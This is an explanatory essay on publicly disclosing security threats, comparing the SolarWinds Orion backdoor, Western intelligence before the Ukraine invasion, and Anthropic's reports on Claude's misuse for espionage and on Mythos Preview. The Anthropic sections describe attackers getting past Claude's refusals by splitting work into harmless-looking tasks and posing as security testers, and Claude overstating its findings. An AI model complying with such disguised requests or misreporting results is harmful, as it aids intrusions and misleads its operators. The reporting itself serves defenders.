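Krebs on Security (2020), a security news site, reported SolarWinds' first estimate of the damage on 15 December. Later estimates of how many organisations the attackers had actually entered were far lower.

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Orion customers | about 33,000 |
| Customers who may have received an altered version | fewer than 18,000 |
| Private companies entered, White House figure of February 2021 | about 100 |
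| Federal agencies entered, White House figure of February 2021 | 9 |

On these figures, the attackers entered only about one in 165 of the organisations that may have received the altered software. The backdoor's design explains much of this gap. It lay dormant for up to two weeks, then contacted the attackers' domain and sent an encoded version of the victim's network name, which let the attackers choose which victims to pursue.

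SolarWinds later complained that journalists had used 18,000 as the number of customers hacked. In a May 2021 filing in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020), it estimated the number at fewer than 100. Some customers had never installed the update, and others had installed it on servers with no internet access. SolarWinds had an interest in a low figure, and it relied partly on a sample of domain-lookup records. But its estimate was close to the government's count.

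The warning was not really a false alarm for the other 17,900 or so organisations, because many had a working backdoor on their network and could not have known in December that nobody would use it. According to MeriTalk, Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the response, stressed that the attackers could have entered far more organisations than they did.

### What publication cost FireEye and gave the attackers

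FireEye's shares fell by as much as 9.8% on the evening it first announced the breach (Sebenius, *Cybersecurity firm FireEye discloses that it was hacked, sending its shares spiraling*, 2020). The next morning they were down 12.2% at $13.63 (Schaeffer's, *FireEye Stock Extinguished After Security Breach*, 2020), which implies a price of about $15.50 before the news. Two weeks later, on 23 December, they reached a five-year high of $25.53. They fell to $22.16 the next day (Schaeffer's, *FireEye Stock Falters Amid Follow-up To Massive Hacking Incident*, 2020), still about 43% above the price before the announcement.

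This should not be read as the market rewarding honesty, because FireEye sells help with break-ins and had just shown that thousands of organisations might need it. A company in another business would have seen its share price fall without the same prospect of new customers. FireEye's reputation also seems to have survived. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King used the case to show clients why a quick response matters, and Congress invited Mandia to give advice as well as evidence.

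From 8 December the attackers knew that FireEye had noticed them, but other victims did not learn where to look until the 13th. According to FireEye, these attackers routinely deleted their backdoors once they had stolen working passwords, so five days' warning could have helped them cover their tracks elsewhere. Mandia did not tell Congress whether they had done so. Staying silent until the 13th would have avoided that risk, but nobody else would have had the rules for detecting the stolen tools during those five days. As of February 2021 FireEye had seen no sign that anyone had used the tools. The countermeasures may have discouraged the attackers, or the attackers may never have intended to use the tools.

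The second disclosure did more damage to the operation. FireEye had found that the backdoor would shut itself down permanently if its domain lookup returned an address in certain ranges. FireEye worked with Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy to use this feature as a kill switch. Intruders who had already moved deeper into a network were still there, but they could no longer easily use the Orion backdoor.

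### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

SolarWinds also disclosed the attack quickly. It told investors on Monday 14 December, two days after FireEye's call, and later shared details of how the attackers had inserted their code. On 30 October 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown.

The SEC alleged that SolarWinds had "long-standing, pervasive, systemic, and material cybersecurity deficiencies" and made misleading statements about them, according to *Defendant Name*, NYU's database entry on the case. The SEC did not object to the company having come forward. SolarWinds replied that victims who share their experience should not "be further victimized" and that the charges would discourage other companies from sharing information.

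In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims. A narrow set of fraud claims about certain cybersecurity disclosures survived, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The parties announced a settlement in principle in July 2025, but on 20 November the SEC dropped the case on terms that bar it from suing again over the same conduct. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives the reason only as "the exercise of its discretion", and the law firm McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the parties did not explain what had changed since July. SolarWinds called the outcome a "vindication", according to SecureWorld's *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC*, but no court decided whether the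 remaining claims were true.

The case is poor evidence on whether regulators punish candour or silence, because neither company stayed silent. FireEye and SolarWinds each disclosed the Orion attack within about two days of learning of it. The SEC sued SolarWinds, whose product had carried the backdoor and whose statements about its own security the SEC considered misleading.

The prospect of a lawsuit can still keep companies quiet. Mandia told Congress that fear of class actions, falling share prices and bad publicity makes victims reluctant to share information quickly, and he asked for a confidential reporting system with protection from liability. Brown's two years as a defendant could add to that reluctance, because at many companies someone in his job would help decide what to say about a breach.

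### Why the second warning led to action

FireEye's two disclosures make a useful comparison because the same company published both within five days. The first, about its stolen tools, led bodies such as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in its *Alert*, to pass on the countermeasures, but there was no particular product to switch off, and nobody had seen the tools in use. The second named a product, Orion. Unlike a family living 5.1 miles from Three Mile Island, any organisation with a decent inventory of its software could work out within minutes whether the warning applied to it.

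Orion's users could also respond effectively on the first night by switching it off, which required no new software. A repair that CISA trusted took longer to arrive. CISA had the legal power to make agencies switch Orion off by noon the next day, but private companies, which made up most of the known victims, had to decide for themselves. The indicators gave them evidence besides FireEye's word. Critics later complained that Anthropic had published no indicators with its November 2025 report on AI-run espionage.

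## American and British intelligence before the invasion of Ukraine

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the American and British governments repeatedly warned that it might. France, many journalists and Ukraine's own president doubted them. People could look at satellite photographs of Russian troops, but they had to take the claims about Russian plots on trust because the two governments would not say how they knew. By contrast, anyone with a copy of Orion could check FireEye's warning by calculating a file hash.

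### From private briefings to a public prediction

The first warnings were private. In early November 2021 William Burns, the director of the CIA, flew to Moscow and told Vladimir Putin what the United States knew about Russia's movements and intentions. Two weeks later, according to *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022), Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed NATO. Regular visits and calls followed. Allies learned much more than the public did, but not who or what the sources were. This was a change from 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and American intelligence officials stopped the White House from telling NATO what it knew.

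The first public warnings were about Russia's troop build-up. On 3 December 2021 The Washington Post reported that US intelligence expected a Russian offensive involving 175,000 troops. Governments released satellite images of the build-up but withheld the sharpest ones to avoid revealing what their satellites could do. Outsiders could compare these images with commercial satellite pictures and with videos people had filmed on phones and dashboard cameras. The equipment also gave some clues about Russia's intentions. Dylan and Maguire ask why Russia would have moved field hospitals, bridging units and spare ammunition to the border for a bluff. But no photograph could show whether Putin had decided to attack. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, February 1, 2022* (2022) still said that the United States did not know what he would do.

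In mid-January the two governments also began to describe secret plots. On 22 January the British Foreign Office said that Moscow was considering installing a puppet government in Kyiv. It named Yevhen Murayev, a former member of Ukraine's parliament, as a possible leader. Murayev denied this. The Foreign Office published no document or recording and did not explain how it knew, so the public could look up Murayev's politics but could not check whether Moscow had chosen him. On 25 January Prime Minister Boris Johnson told Parliament that the intelligence was "compelling".

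By 11 February American officials were warning that Russia could invade within days. Some press reports gave the date as 16 February, but no attack came that day. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade. When a reporter asked how he knew, he referred only to America's intelligence capability. Russia attacked on 24 February.

The Biden administration had also acted on its own warning. On 14 February the State Department's *Department Press Briefing* (2022) announced changes to its staffing in Ukraine and called them "absolutely necessary" for the safety of Americans. Moving diplomats is disruptive and expensive, so this was some evidence that the administration believed its warning, though not that the warning was correct.

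Dylan and Maguire distinguish between raw intelligence, such as a recording; a finished report that assesses it; and a public statement that gives only the findings. Before the invasion, London and Washington mostly released statements of findings, apart from satellite images and confidential briefings to trusted journalists. Britain did indicate how sure it was. In late 2021 its analysts judged an invasion "highly likely", which on their fixed scale means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%.

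### The reporter who asked for proof

On 3 February Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, said that Russia was considering making a fake video of a Ukrainian attack as an excuse for invading. The video would show explosions, corpses, actors playing mourners and wrecked military equipment. Price added that this was one of several options and that the United States did not know whether Russia would use it (State Department, 2022).

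Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for the evidence. Price said the claim came from declassified intelligence. When Lee asked where that intelligence was, Price answered, "I just delivered it." Lee objected that a statement from Price was not evidence. Price said the government had to protect its sources and methods, then suggested that people who doubted the government might prefer to "find solace" in Russian information. Axios' *AP reporter confronts Biden spokesperson over Russia allegations* (2022) called the exchange heated.

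However, Price made a good point when he said that if Russia never made the video, this would not show that it had never planned to. Lee replied that this made Price's claim unprovable, which was true for anyone who had seen only the press briefing. A warning can stop the thing it predicts, which Dylan and Maguire call a self-negating prophecy. Britain sent troops to Kuwait in 1961 because it expected an Iraqi attack, and no attack came. Nobody could tell from this alone whether the troops had deterred Iraq or the intelligence had been wrong.

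An unsupported assertion can still be worth something. How much depends on how much likelier officials are to make it when it is true than when it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing the claim if true ÷ chance of hearing it if false)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that Russia is planning the video. If officials are three times as likely to make this claim when it is true as when it is false, hearing it should raise her estimate to 56%. If past experience has convinced her that they are only one and a half times as likely, her estimate should rise to 39%. A recording of the planners that was 30 times as likely to exist if the plot was real should instead raise her estimate to 93%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Lee and Price could reasonably disagree about the same statement.

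Officials sometimes offered their own confidence in place of evidence, which works only if their confident claims have rarely been wrong. A Pentagon spokesman who accused Russia of fabricating Ukrainian provocations said he could not give much more detail, but hoped reporters would infer from his confidence that the information was credible.

### The Iraqi weapons claims of 2003

Lee told Price he remembered the "WMDs in Iraq". In February 2003 Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. George Tenet, who led the American intelligence agencies, sat behind him. The United States and its allies invaded the following month and found no stockpiles of such weapons.

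Powell had shown more evidence than Price did. He played intercepted conversations and displayed satellite photographs, but his audience had to rely on American analysts to say what the speakers meant and what was inside the buildings. Showing raw material does not help much if only the organisation making the claim can interpret it.

The presentation also left out much of the doubt about the intelligence. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, compares the Iraq case with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States showed the UN photographs of Soviet missiles. Officials presented intelligence as "facts beyond dispute" in both cases, but were right only about Cuba. Britain's Butler review concluded in 2004 that governments should explain the limits of intelligence and separate assessment from advocacy more clearly.

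The American and British governments used intelligence in 2003 to justify a war they wanted to start, whereas in 2022 they were trying to prevent one and would have been embarrassed if Russia had not invaded. This was a good reason to trust them more the second time. They still had interests of their own, such as persuading France and Germany to take a harder line, which made French officials suspicious.

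The Iraq war damaged trust in American and British intelligence for nearly two decades, and the scepticism it caused was sometimes mistaken. French analysts, who had doubted the American case for war in 2003, assumed in 2022 that Russia was bluffing. France's public statements suggested almost until the eve of the invasion that Russia would not attack, and the head of its military intelligence, General Eric Vidaud, later lost his job. Russian officials also often cited Iraq to discredit the warnings.

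### Why the governments withheld their evidence

Governments protect sources and methods because an opponent who learns how someone is watching can stop it. If a government publishes an intercepted call, the speakers will know to change phones. If it publishes a remark made in a meeting of five people, the opponent's security service will know whom to question, and the informant may go to prison or die.

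Publishing intelligence can make it harder to collect more. In 1927, Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, accused the Soviet Union of espionage, and his government quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams to prove it. The Soviets changed their codes. Dylan and Maguire write that for most of the next two decades, British codebreakers were much less able to read the Soviets' most secret diplomatic messages. The CIA likewise concluded in 1963 that publishing so much about the Cuban missiles had damaged its ability to collect intelligence.

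Publishing intelligence also invites deception. Burton Gerber, a former head of the CIA's Moscow station, warned just before the invasion that Putin might be planting stories for the Americans to find. If Putin knew which channel was leaking, he could use it to plant a false plot, let Washington announce the plot, and then discredit the next warning.

To manage these risks, the White House brought in declassification experts, and Britain set up a process to vet each item. Britain's process was fast enough that, according to one insider, highly classified material could be on his desk one day and public the next. It is not publicly known whether either country lost a source because of the disclosures.

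### Showing the evidence to a trusted intermediary

A government in this position faces what the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call a disclosure dilemma. Publishing what it knows would help expose a state that is breaking international rules, but it would also let others adapt in ways that hurt the government. The dilemma exists only when both conditions hold. If the source is already useless, for example, the government loses nothing by publishing.

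Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that disclosing intelligence without its sensitive details often fails, for two reasons. Other people may need those details to act or to investigate further. And a government that accuses a rival nearly always has a stake in the outcome, so its audience will suspect manipulation if it gives only conclusions. Price faced the second problem. Carnegie and Carson write that states choosing between revealing such details and withholding them most often say nothing, as the United States did in 1978 when it had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme.

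Their solution is to give the secret evidence to an international organisation that can both protect it and judge it. This happens in three stages:

1. A state shows the evidence to a few vetted staff, who store it securely.
2. The organisation checks whether the evidence is accurate.
3. It publishes its conclusions and whatever supporting detail it can safely release.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is their main example from security. Suppose an informant tells a government about a hidden uranium plant. The government can tell the agency where to look, and inspectors can ask to visit. If they find the plant, the rest of the world can rely on the inspectors' report without hearing about the informant.

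*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But the agency also gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from better secrecy.

An intermediary doesn't need to be leakproof. One official told Carnegie and Carson that his organisation's members expected a few states to break into some of its systems, but the protections still kept out everyone else. A harder problem is that states choose what to hand over, so an honest intermediary can confirm that a document is real without knowing about another that contradicts it. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) notes that sharing also creates risks for the intermediary, though he considers it critical to verifying arms control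 agreements.

No intermediary assessed the claims about Russian plots. The UN Security Council could not have done so because Russia is a permanent member. NATO received private briefings, but Russia and many neutral countries would not have accepted its judgement. An intermediary would have had to work within hours and could not have inspected a video that did not yet exist. But it could have given Lee more than Price's word by saying whether it had seen the underlying reports, whether they came from more than one source and whether Price had described them fairly. The independent assessors of AI companies could make similar statements about confidential logs.

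### Deterrence, pretexts and allies

The boldest aim of the disclosures was to stop the invasion. *Coercive Disclosure* (Riemer and Sobelman, 2019) describes how Israel publishes intelligence to pressure its enemies. Exposing a secret plan can remove the advantage of surprise and encourage others to punish the planner. The Americans combined exposure with a threat of sanctions, whose cost to Russia would be "immense", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (18 February 2022).

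The disclosures did not deter Putin from invading. In a later article, Riemer and Sobelman acknowledge that coercive disclosure can fail against an opponent who is determined or able to withstand public pressure, and Putin seems to have been both. Dylan and Maguire ask whether exposure made it harder for him to back down without losing face. That is possible, but Russia had always denied that it planned to invade, so Putin could have sent his troops home and mocked the Americans as hysterical. Russian records may one day show whether the warnings delayed or disrupted his plans.

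The disclosures were much more successful at denying Russia a pretext. By February they focused less on troops and more on fabricated excuses for war, perhaps because officials no longer expected to deter Putin. Rovner (2022), in *Intelligence and War*, calls this a "prebuttal". People who had heard the warnings had a reason to look closely at any supposed Ukrainian atrocity. Open-source investigators, who work from public material such as videos and satellite images, quickly exposed several Russian fakes.

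The governments can't take all the credit for that, because the investigators needed little secret intelligence and many of the fakes were crude. Russia invaded even without a convincing excuse, so removing the pretext did not protect Ukraine, but it did make it harder for Russia to divide and confuse other countries as it had in 2014.

The effect on allies was mixed. In December the new German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, still described Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia, as a private business project. By mid-February he had warned of serious consequences and called Russia's claim of genocide in eastern Ukraine "ridiculous". But he would not publicly threaten to cancel the pipeline until Russia recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent, just before it invaded.

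Dylan and Maguire think publication helped because legislators and journalists began to ask allied governments why they were not doing more. This seems plausible, but private briefings, diplomacy and the growing Russian army also put pressure on those governments. The invasion probably did the most to unite the allies behind heavy sanctions. The earlier warnings gave them time to prepare those sanctions and made it difficult for anyone to claim that Ukraine had provoked the war.

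### Zelensky's complaint and Ukraine's preparations

Ukraine had the most to gain from an accurate warning but also bore most of the economic cost. On 28 January 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky told foreign reporters in Kyiv that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. He objected to foreign leaders speaking as if war would start the next day, though he did not deny the threat from Russia, which Ukraine had lived with since 2014.

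In August 2022, Volodymyr Zelensky defended his decision not to warn Ukrainians more forcefully. He told The Washington Post that a stronger warning would have cost the country $7 billion a month from October 2021, and that so many people would have fled that Russia would have conquered Ukraine in three days.

The $7 billion is a politician's estimate of a loss that did not happen, made while defending his own record. Ukraine's economy produced about $200 billion in 2021, or less than $17 billion a month, so he was claiming a very large loss, equal to roughly 40% of output. The concern behind the estimate was still reasonable, because a country that might be invaded loses money when investors move it elsewhere, whether or not they are panicking.

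Critics said Zelensky's reassurances left people less prepared than they could have been. Biden said in June 2022 that Zelensky had not wanted to hear the American warning. After the August interview, Ukrainian critics argued that families could have moved children and elderly relatives to safety had they known how serious the danger was. Ukraine's parliament approved a state of emergency only on 23 February, the day before the invasion.

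It is hard to say who was right, because nobody knows how many people would have left or whether their departure would have weakened the defence. Kyiv did not fall in three days, but it might have held out even if Zelensky's calm had made little difference. He could also have allowed quieter preparations without announcing that war was certain. Hospitals near the border could have stocked up on blood, and local officials could have planned evacuations. Some of this would have become public and frightened investors, though probably less than a presidential speech would have.

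## Anthropic's report on AI-run espionage, November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Like the American officials who described Russian plots in 2022, Anthropic published its conclusions but kept most of its evidence private. Many security researchers doubted that Claude had done as much of the hacking as the company claimed, but they had no way to check.

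Anthropic's threat intelligence team had been publishing accounts of misuse since March 2025. Anthropic's August report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), covered a large extortion operation, a North Korean employment fraud and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. Anthropic said that people mostly did not direct the work in the November case, unlike in the hacking cases it had described that summer.

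### The campaign

Anthropic called the group GTG-1002. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company detected the group in mid-September, and that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into "a handful" of them. The targets, which Anthropic did not name, included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

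The attackers first built a program that passed instructions to many copies of Claude and collected the results. After an operator entered a target, Claude surveyed the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it collected passwords, searched databases and sorted the stolen material by intelligence value. People approved the main steps, such as the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them.

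Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The attackers got around the training by splitting each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Most of their tools were free programs that real testers also use.

Claude also made mistakes. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

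### Who learned of it first

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, told Congress in December that Anthropic detected the group within two weeks of its first confirmed attack. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, worked with the authorities and notified affected organisations "as appropriate". On that timetable, a victim might have heard from Anthropic more than three weeks after the first break-in.

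Anthropic also gave technical indicators to partners, including other AI labs with which it has agreements to share threat information. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic detected it.

This staged disclosure sensibly began with victims and other labs, who could act on the details, before reaching the public, who mostly could not. But Anthropic did not explain why it waited another seven weeks after the ten-day response to publish. It may have needed the time to finish its analysis or to avoid disrupting an official investigation. Meanwhile, security teams outside its group of partners did not know that anyone was attacking networks this way.

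### What the 80 to 90% figure measures

Anthropic claimed that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the work, but it described that work in different ways. The full report applies the figure to "tactical operations", while a shorter public post with the same title applies it to "the campaign", which sounds like a larger claim.

The difference matters because people had built the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building it the hardest part of the system. He estimated that the hacking would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, but said it still needed a human operator and was "not fully automatic".

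In one of the report's two examples with timings, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator therefore accounted for about 1% to 14% of the time in each case, excluding the time spent building the framework. Time is also a poor measure of control, because an operator can make the most important decision of the day, such as whether to break into a government agency, in five minutes. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six such decisions in each hacking campaign.

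Anthropic relied heavily on speed as evidence of autonomy, but its public post initially said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", so the original figure was probably hundreds of times too high.

Even the corrected rate is too fast for someone typing instructions by hand, but it does not show whether Claude or the attackers' own program was choosing the next step. The report partly supports both readings. It says that Claude broke attacks down into tasks, but also that the framework's logic managed the move between phases. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still did not know how often people had intervened or which tasks AI had really accelerated. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

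Anthropic's attribution to China was just as hard to check. The company had "high confidence" in it, but the November report did not give the evidence. Klein and Graham later said that the group's infrastructure resembled that of earlier Chinese state hackers, its targets matched Chinese government interests, and its operators kept Chinese office hours, with breaks for lunch and public holidays. The working hours are suggestive, but an impostor could imitate them. The infrastructure is probably better evidence, but Anthropic did not publish it.

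### The missing indicators

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise like those FireEye had published in 2020. He also said the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that security products could already detect them. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

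Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop.

A company could have several good reasons to withhold these technical details. Publishing the attackers' prompts would show other people how to deceive Claude, and perhaps other models too. Traces from a victim's network could reveal who the victim was. The group could use a list of known servers to decide which ones to abandon. Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, worried that China was already watching how Anthropic had detected the attack. Some indicators would also have been useless. The file hash of a common scanning tool, for example, would match the copies used by legitimate security testers.

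These reasons justify withholding some of the material, but they are less convincing as reasons for publishing no traces at all. The group knew from the account bans that Anthropic had noticed it, and had two months to move before the November report. Even a partial list of network addresses might have helped an organisation search its old logs, though it might not have caught much because the group had hidden its location behind a private network.

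Private sharing also leaves out the organisations least able to protect themselves. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, said that hospitals, schools and small businesses often rely on slow, manual defences. Few of them are likely to have an agreement with an AI lab.

One of Anthropic's partners could have helped by stating publicly that the indicators matched real intrusions, much as nuclear inspectors can confirm a secret tip without revealing its source. Sceptics would still have had to take the partner's word for it, but they would not have had to rely only on the company whose product was involved.

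Beaumont's complaint about off-the-shelf techniques is weaker. Graham agreed that the group had used no fundamentally new methods, but old methods work well against organisations that are slow to repair known flaws. Coates cited figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that flaws in devices at the edge of a network took a median of 32 days to repair. Attackers can begin mass exploitation within a median of five days for flaws on CISA's list of those already being exploited. If AI lets one operator try ordinary methods on many targets at once, the operator will breach more of them before they repair their flaws.

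### Whether the report was marketing

Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the announcement "marketing guff", according to BleepingComputer. His criticism is understandable, because customers could take a report that Claude can do the work of ten hackers as evidence that Claude is very capable. Anthropic also advised security teams to try using AI for defence, which it sells, and mentioned that its own investigators had used Claude extensively. Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* argues that such disclosures had strengthened the company's reputation for transparency.

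Some critics also suspected a political motive. The Stack reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear to get rules that would favour it. At the hearing, Graham did ask Congress to keep advanced AI chips out of China, which could also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

None of this shows the report was false. Anthropic admitted that its product had helped spies steal data from real organisations, and that Claude had invented some of its results. An advertiser might have left out both facts. But if Semafor is right that candour improves the company's image, these admissions are only modest evidence of good faith.

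Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, accepted that the attack had happened but wondered why Chinese spies would use a closely monitored American model when they could have built something private. She suspected they "did want to be seen", perhaps as a message to Washington. This is possible, but it fits badly with the group's efforts to hide. Graham said the group had spread its work across many accounts and disguised where its traffic came from.

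### The hearing in Congress

Anthropic said it was publishing the case to help industry, governments and researchers strengthen their defences. The clearest result came on 26 November, 13 days after publication, when the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify. Graham appeared in his place on 17 December.

Members of both parties took the warning seriously, though some claimed more than Anthropic had. Representative Seth Magaziner said that China had just launched an AI-powered attack on "U.S. organizations", and used this to argue against selling advanced Nvidia chips to China. Graham's written testimony described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may have been American, but Anthropic had not presented the campaign as an attack on the United States. CyberScoop's article on the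 dispute opened by saying that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said that most of the attempts failed. Journalists had made a similar mistake with the 18,000 possible recipients of the SolarWinds backdoor.

The hearing also revealed gaps in the official response. One member asked how much CISA and its parent department could see of incidents like this, and Graham said he did not know. Another wanted to thank the officials who had worked with Anthropic, but Graham could not say which part of the department they belonged to. Graham asked for stronger channels between AI labs and the government. Representative Shri Thanedar urged Congress to renew a law, due to expire on 30 January 2026, that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats.

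Much of the practical response did not depend on publication, since Anthropic banned the accounts, improved its detection and shared its findings privately with other labs. The report gave other organizations no product to switch off and no specific flaw to repair, so CISA could not have responded with an order like the one that made agencies disconnect Orion overnight. The report was more useful as a warning about the coming year than as a call for emergency action.

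### AI-run attacks in 2026

Anthropic had predicted that many more attackers would use these methods, including groups with less skill and money. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the approach had spread to "every class of actors" the company had investigated. In most of the hacking operations it described, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what to steal. The hackers used ordinary Claude models, not the more powerful Mythos models covered by a separate warning in April 2026.

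A group that Anthropic linked to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rewrite its malware whenever security software recognised it. Criminals connected to the ShinyHunters extortion group took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also describes two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system found more than a dozen possible unknown software flaws in a month.

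These cases all come from Anthropic, which chose them because they were unusual, but there is some outside support. Microsoft had separately described one of the Russian group's methods in July 2026, though that does not confirm what Claude did. Researchers at New York University had built a similar attack framework around ChatGPT before Anthropic's November report came out. In December 2025, Coates told Congress about a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers on a live network. Together, these findings make it likely that Anthropic was right about the direction of AI-run attacks.

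Later attacks do not show that the original report was well supported. They cannot prove that Claude did 80 to 90% of GTG-1002's hacking or that China was responsible, just as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not prove that Moscow had planned the fake video Ned Price described. In November 2025, readers without access to the private indicators had a detailed account from a company in a good position to know, but almost nothing to test it against. They could reasonably believe that the campaign had happened and doubt the percentage.

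Anthropic published more evidence that outsiders could use in 2026. Its September report's account of the Russian group has a section headed "Indicators of compromise", and a news story carried by WDBO, a Florida radio station, says the report includes snippets of malicious code and prompts. The cases differ, and some of the GTG-1002 material may have been more sensitive. But Anthropic evidently decided it could safely publish some evidence of this kind, which makes its failure to publish any in November 2025 harder to defend.

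## Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic warned of attacks that had not yet happened, unlike the one described in its November 2025 report. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public, but gave a few dozen organisations early access so that they could repair their software before attackers obtained a similar model.

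FireEye had published file hashes that helped defenders and gave the attackers little information. Nearly all of Anthropic's evidence for its warning was too dangerous to publish, because a description of an unrepaired flaw helps an attacker at least as much as a defender, and developers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found.

### The model and the early-access scheme

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave three examples that developers had already fixed. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. The third was a set of flaws in Linux that the model had combined to gain complete control of a computer from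 an ordinary user account.

The early-access scheme, Project Glasswing, had 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

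*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a post by Anthropic staff (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), presented the technical evidence. Anthropic had tested whether its models could turn known Firefox flaws into exploits (working attacks). An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which limits what an attack can reach, so these exploits would not necessarily have worked against ordinary Firefox users.

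Finding flaws was also cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, and the instructions were little more than a request to find a vulnerability. By publishing this, Anthropic showed attackers how little effort they might need once they had a good enough model, which is the hazard of drawing attention that Bostrom describes. But Anthropic had already lost some control over the timing. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a draft post warning of the danger had leaked before the announcement because of human error and a misconfigured publishing system.

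### From a private report to public details

Anthropic handled the flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. For open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, the process usually runs like this:

1. A Claude model finds a possible flaw.
2. One of six outside security firms reproduces it, judges its severity and writes a report.
3. Anthropic sends the report privately to the maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after the software.
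4. The maintainers write and release a repair, called a patch.
5. Users install the patch.
6. Anthropic publishes the technical details.

For flaws reported in 2026, maintainers have 90 days before Anthropic may publish. If they release a patch, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before giving full details. The deadline discourages maintainers from leaving users exposed indefinitely, and the extra 45 days give users time to install the patch.

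That second wait matters because attackers can compare the patched code with the old code to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. Carlini and colleagues reported that this work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks per flaw, but that Mythos Preview could do it without human help, starting from the flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* has since set shorter deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027: 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, followed by a 30-day wait after a patch. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

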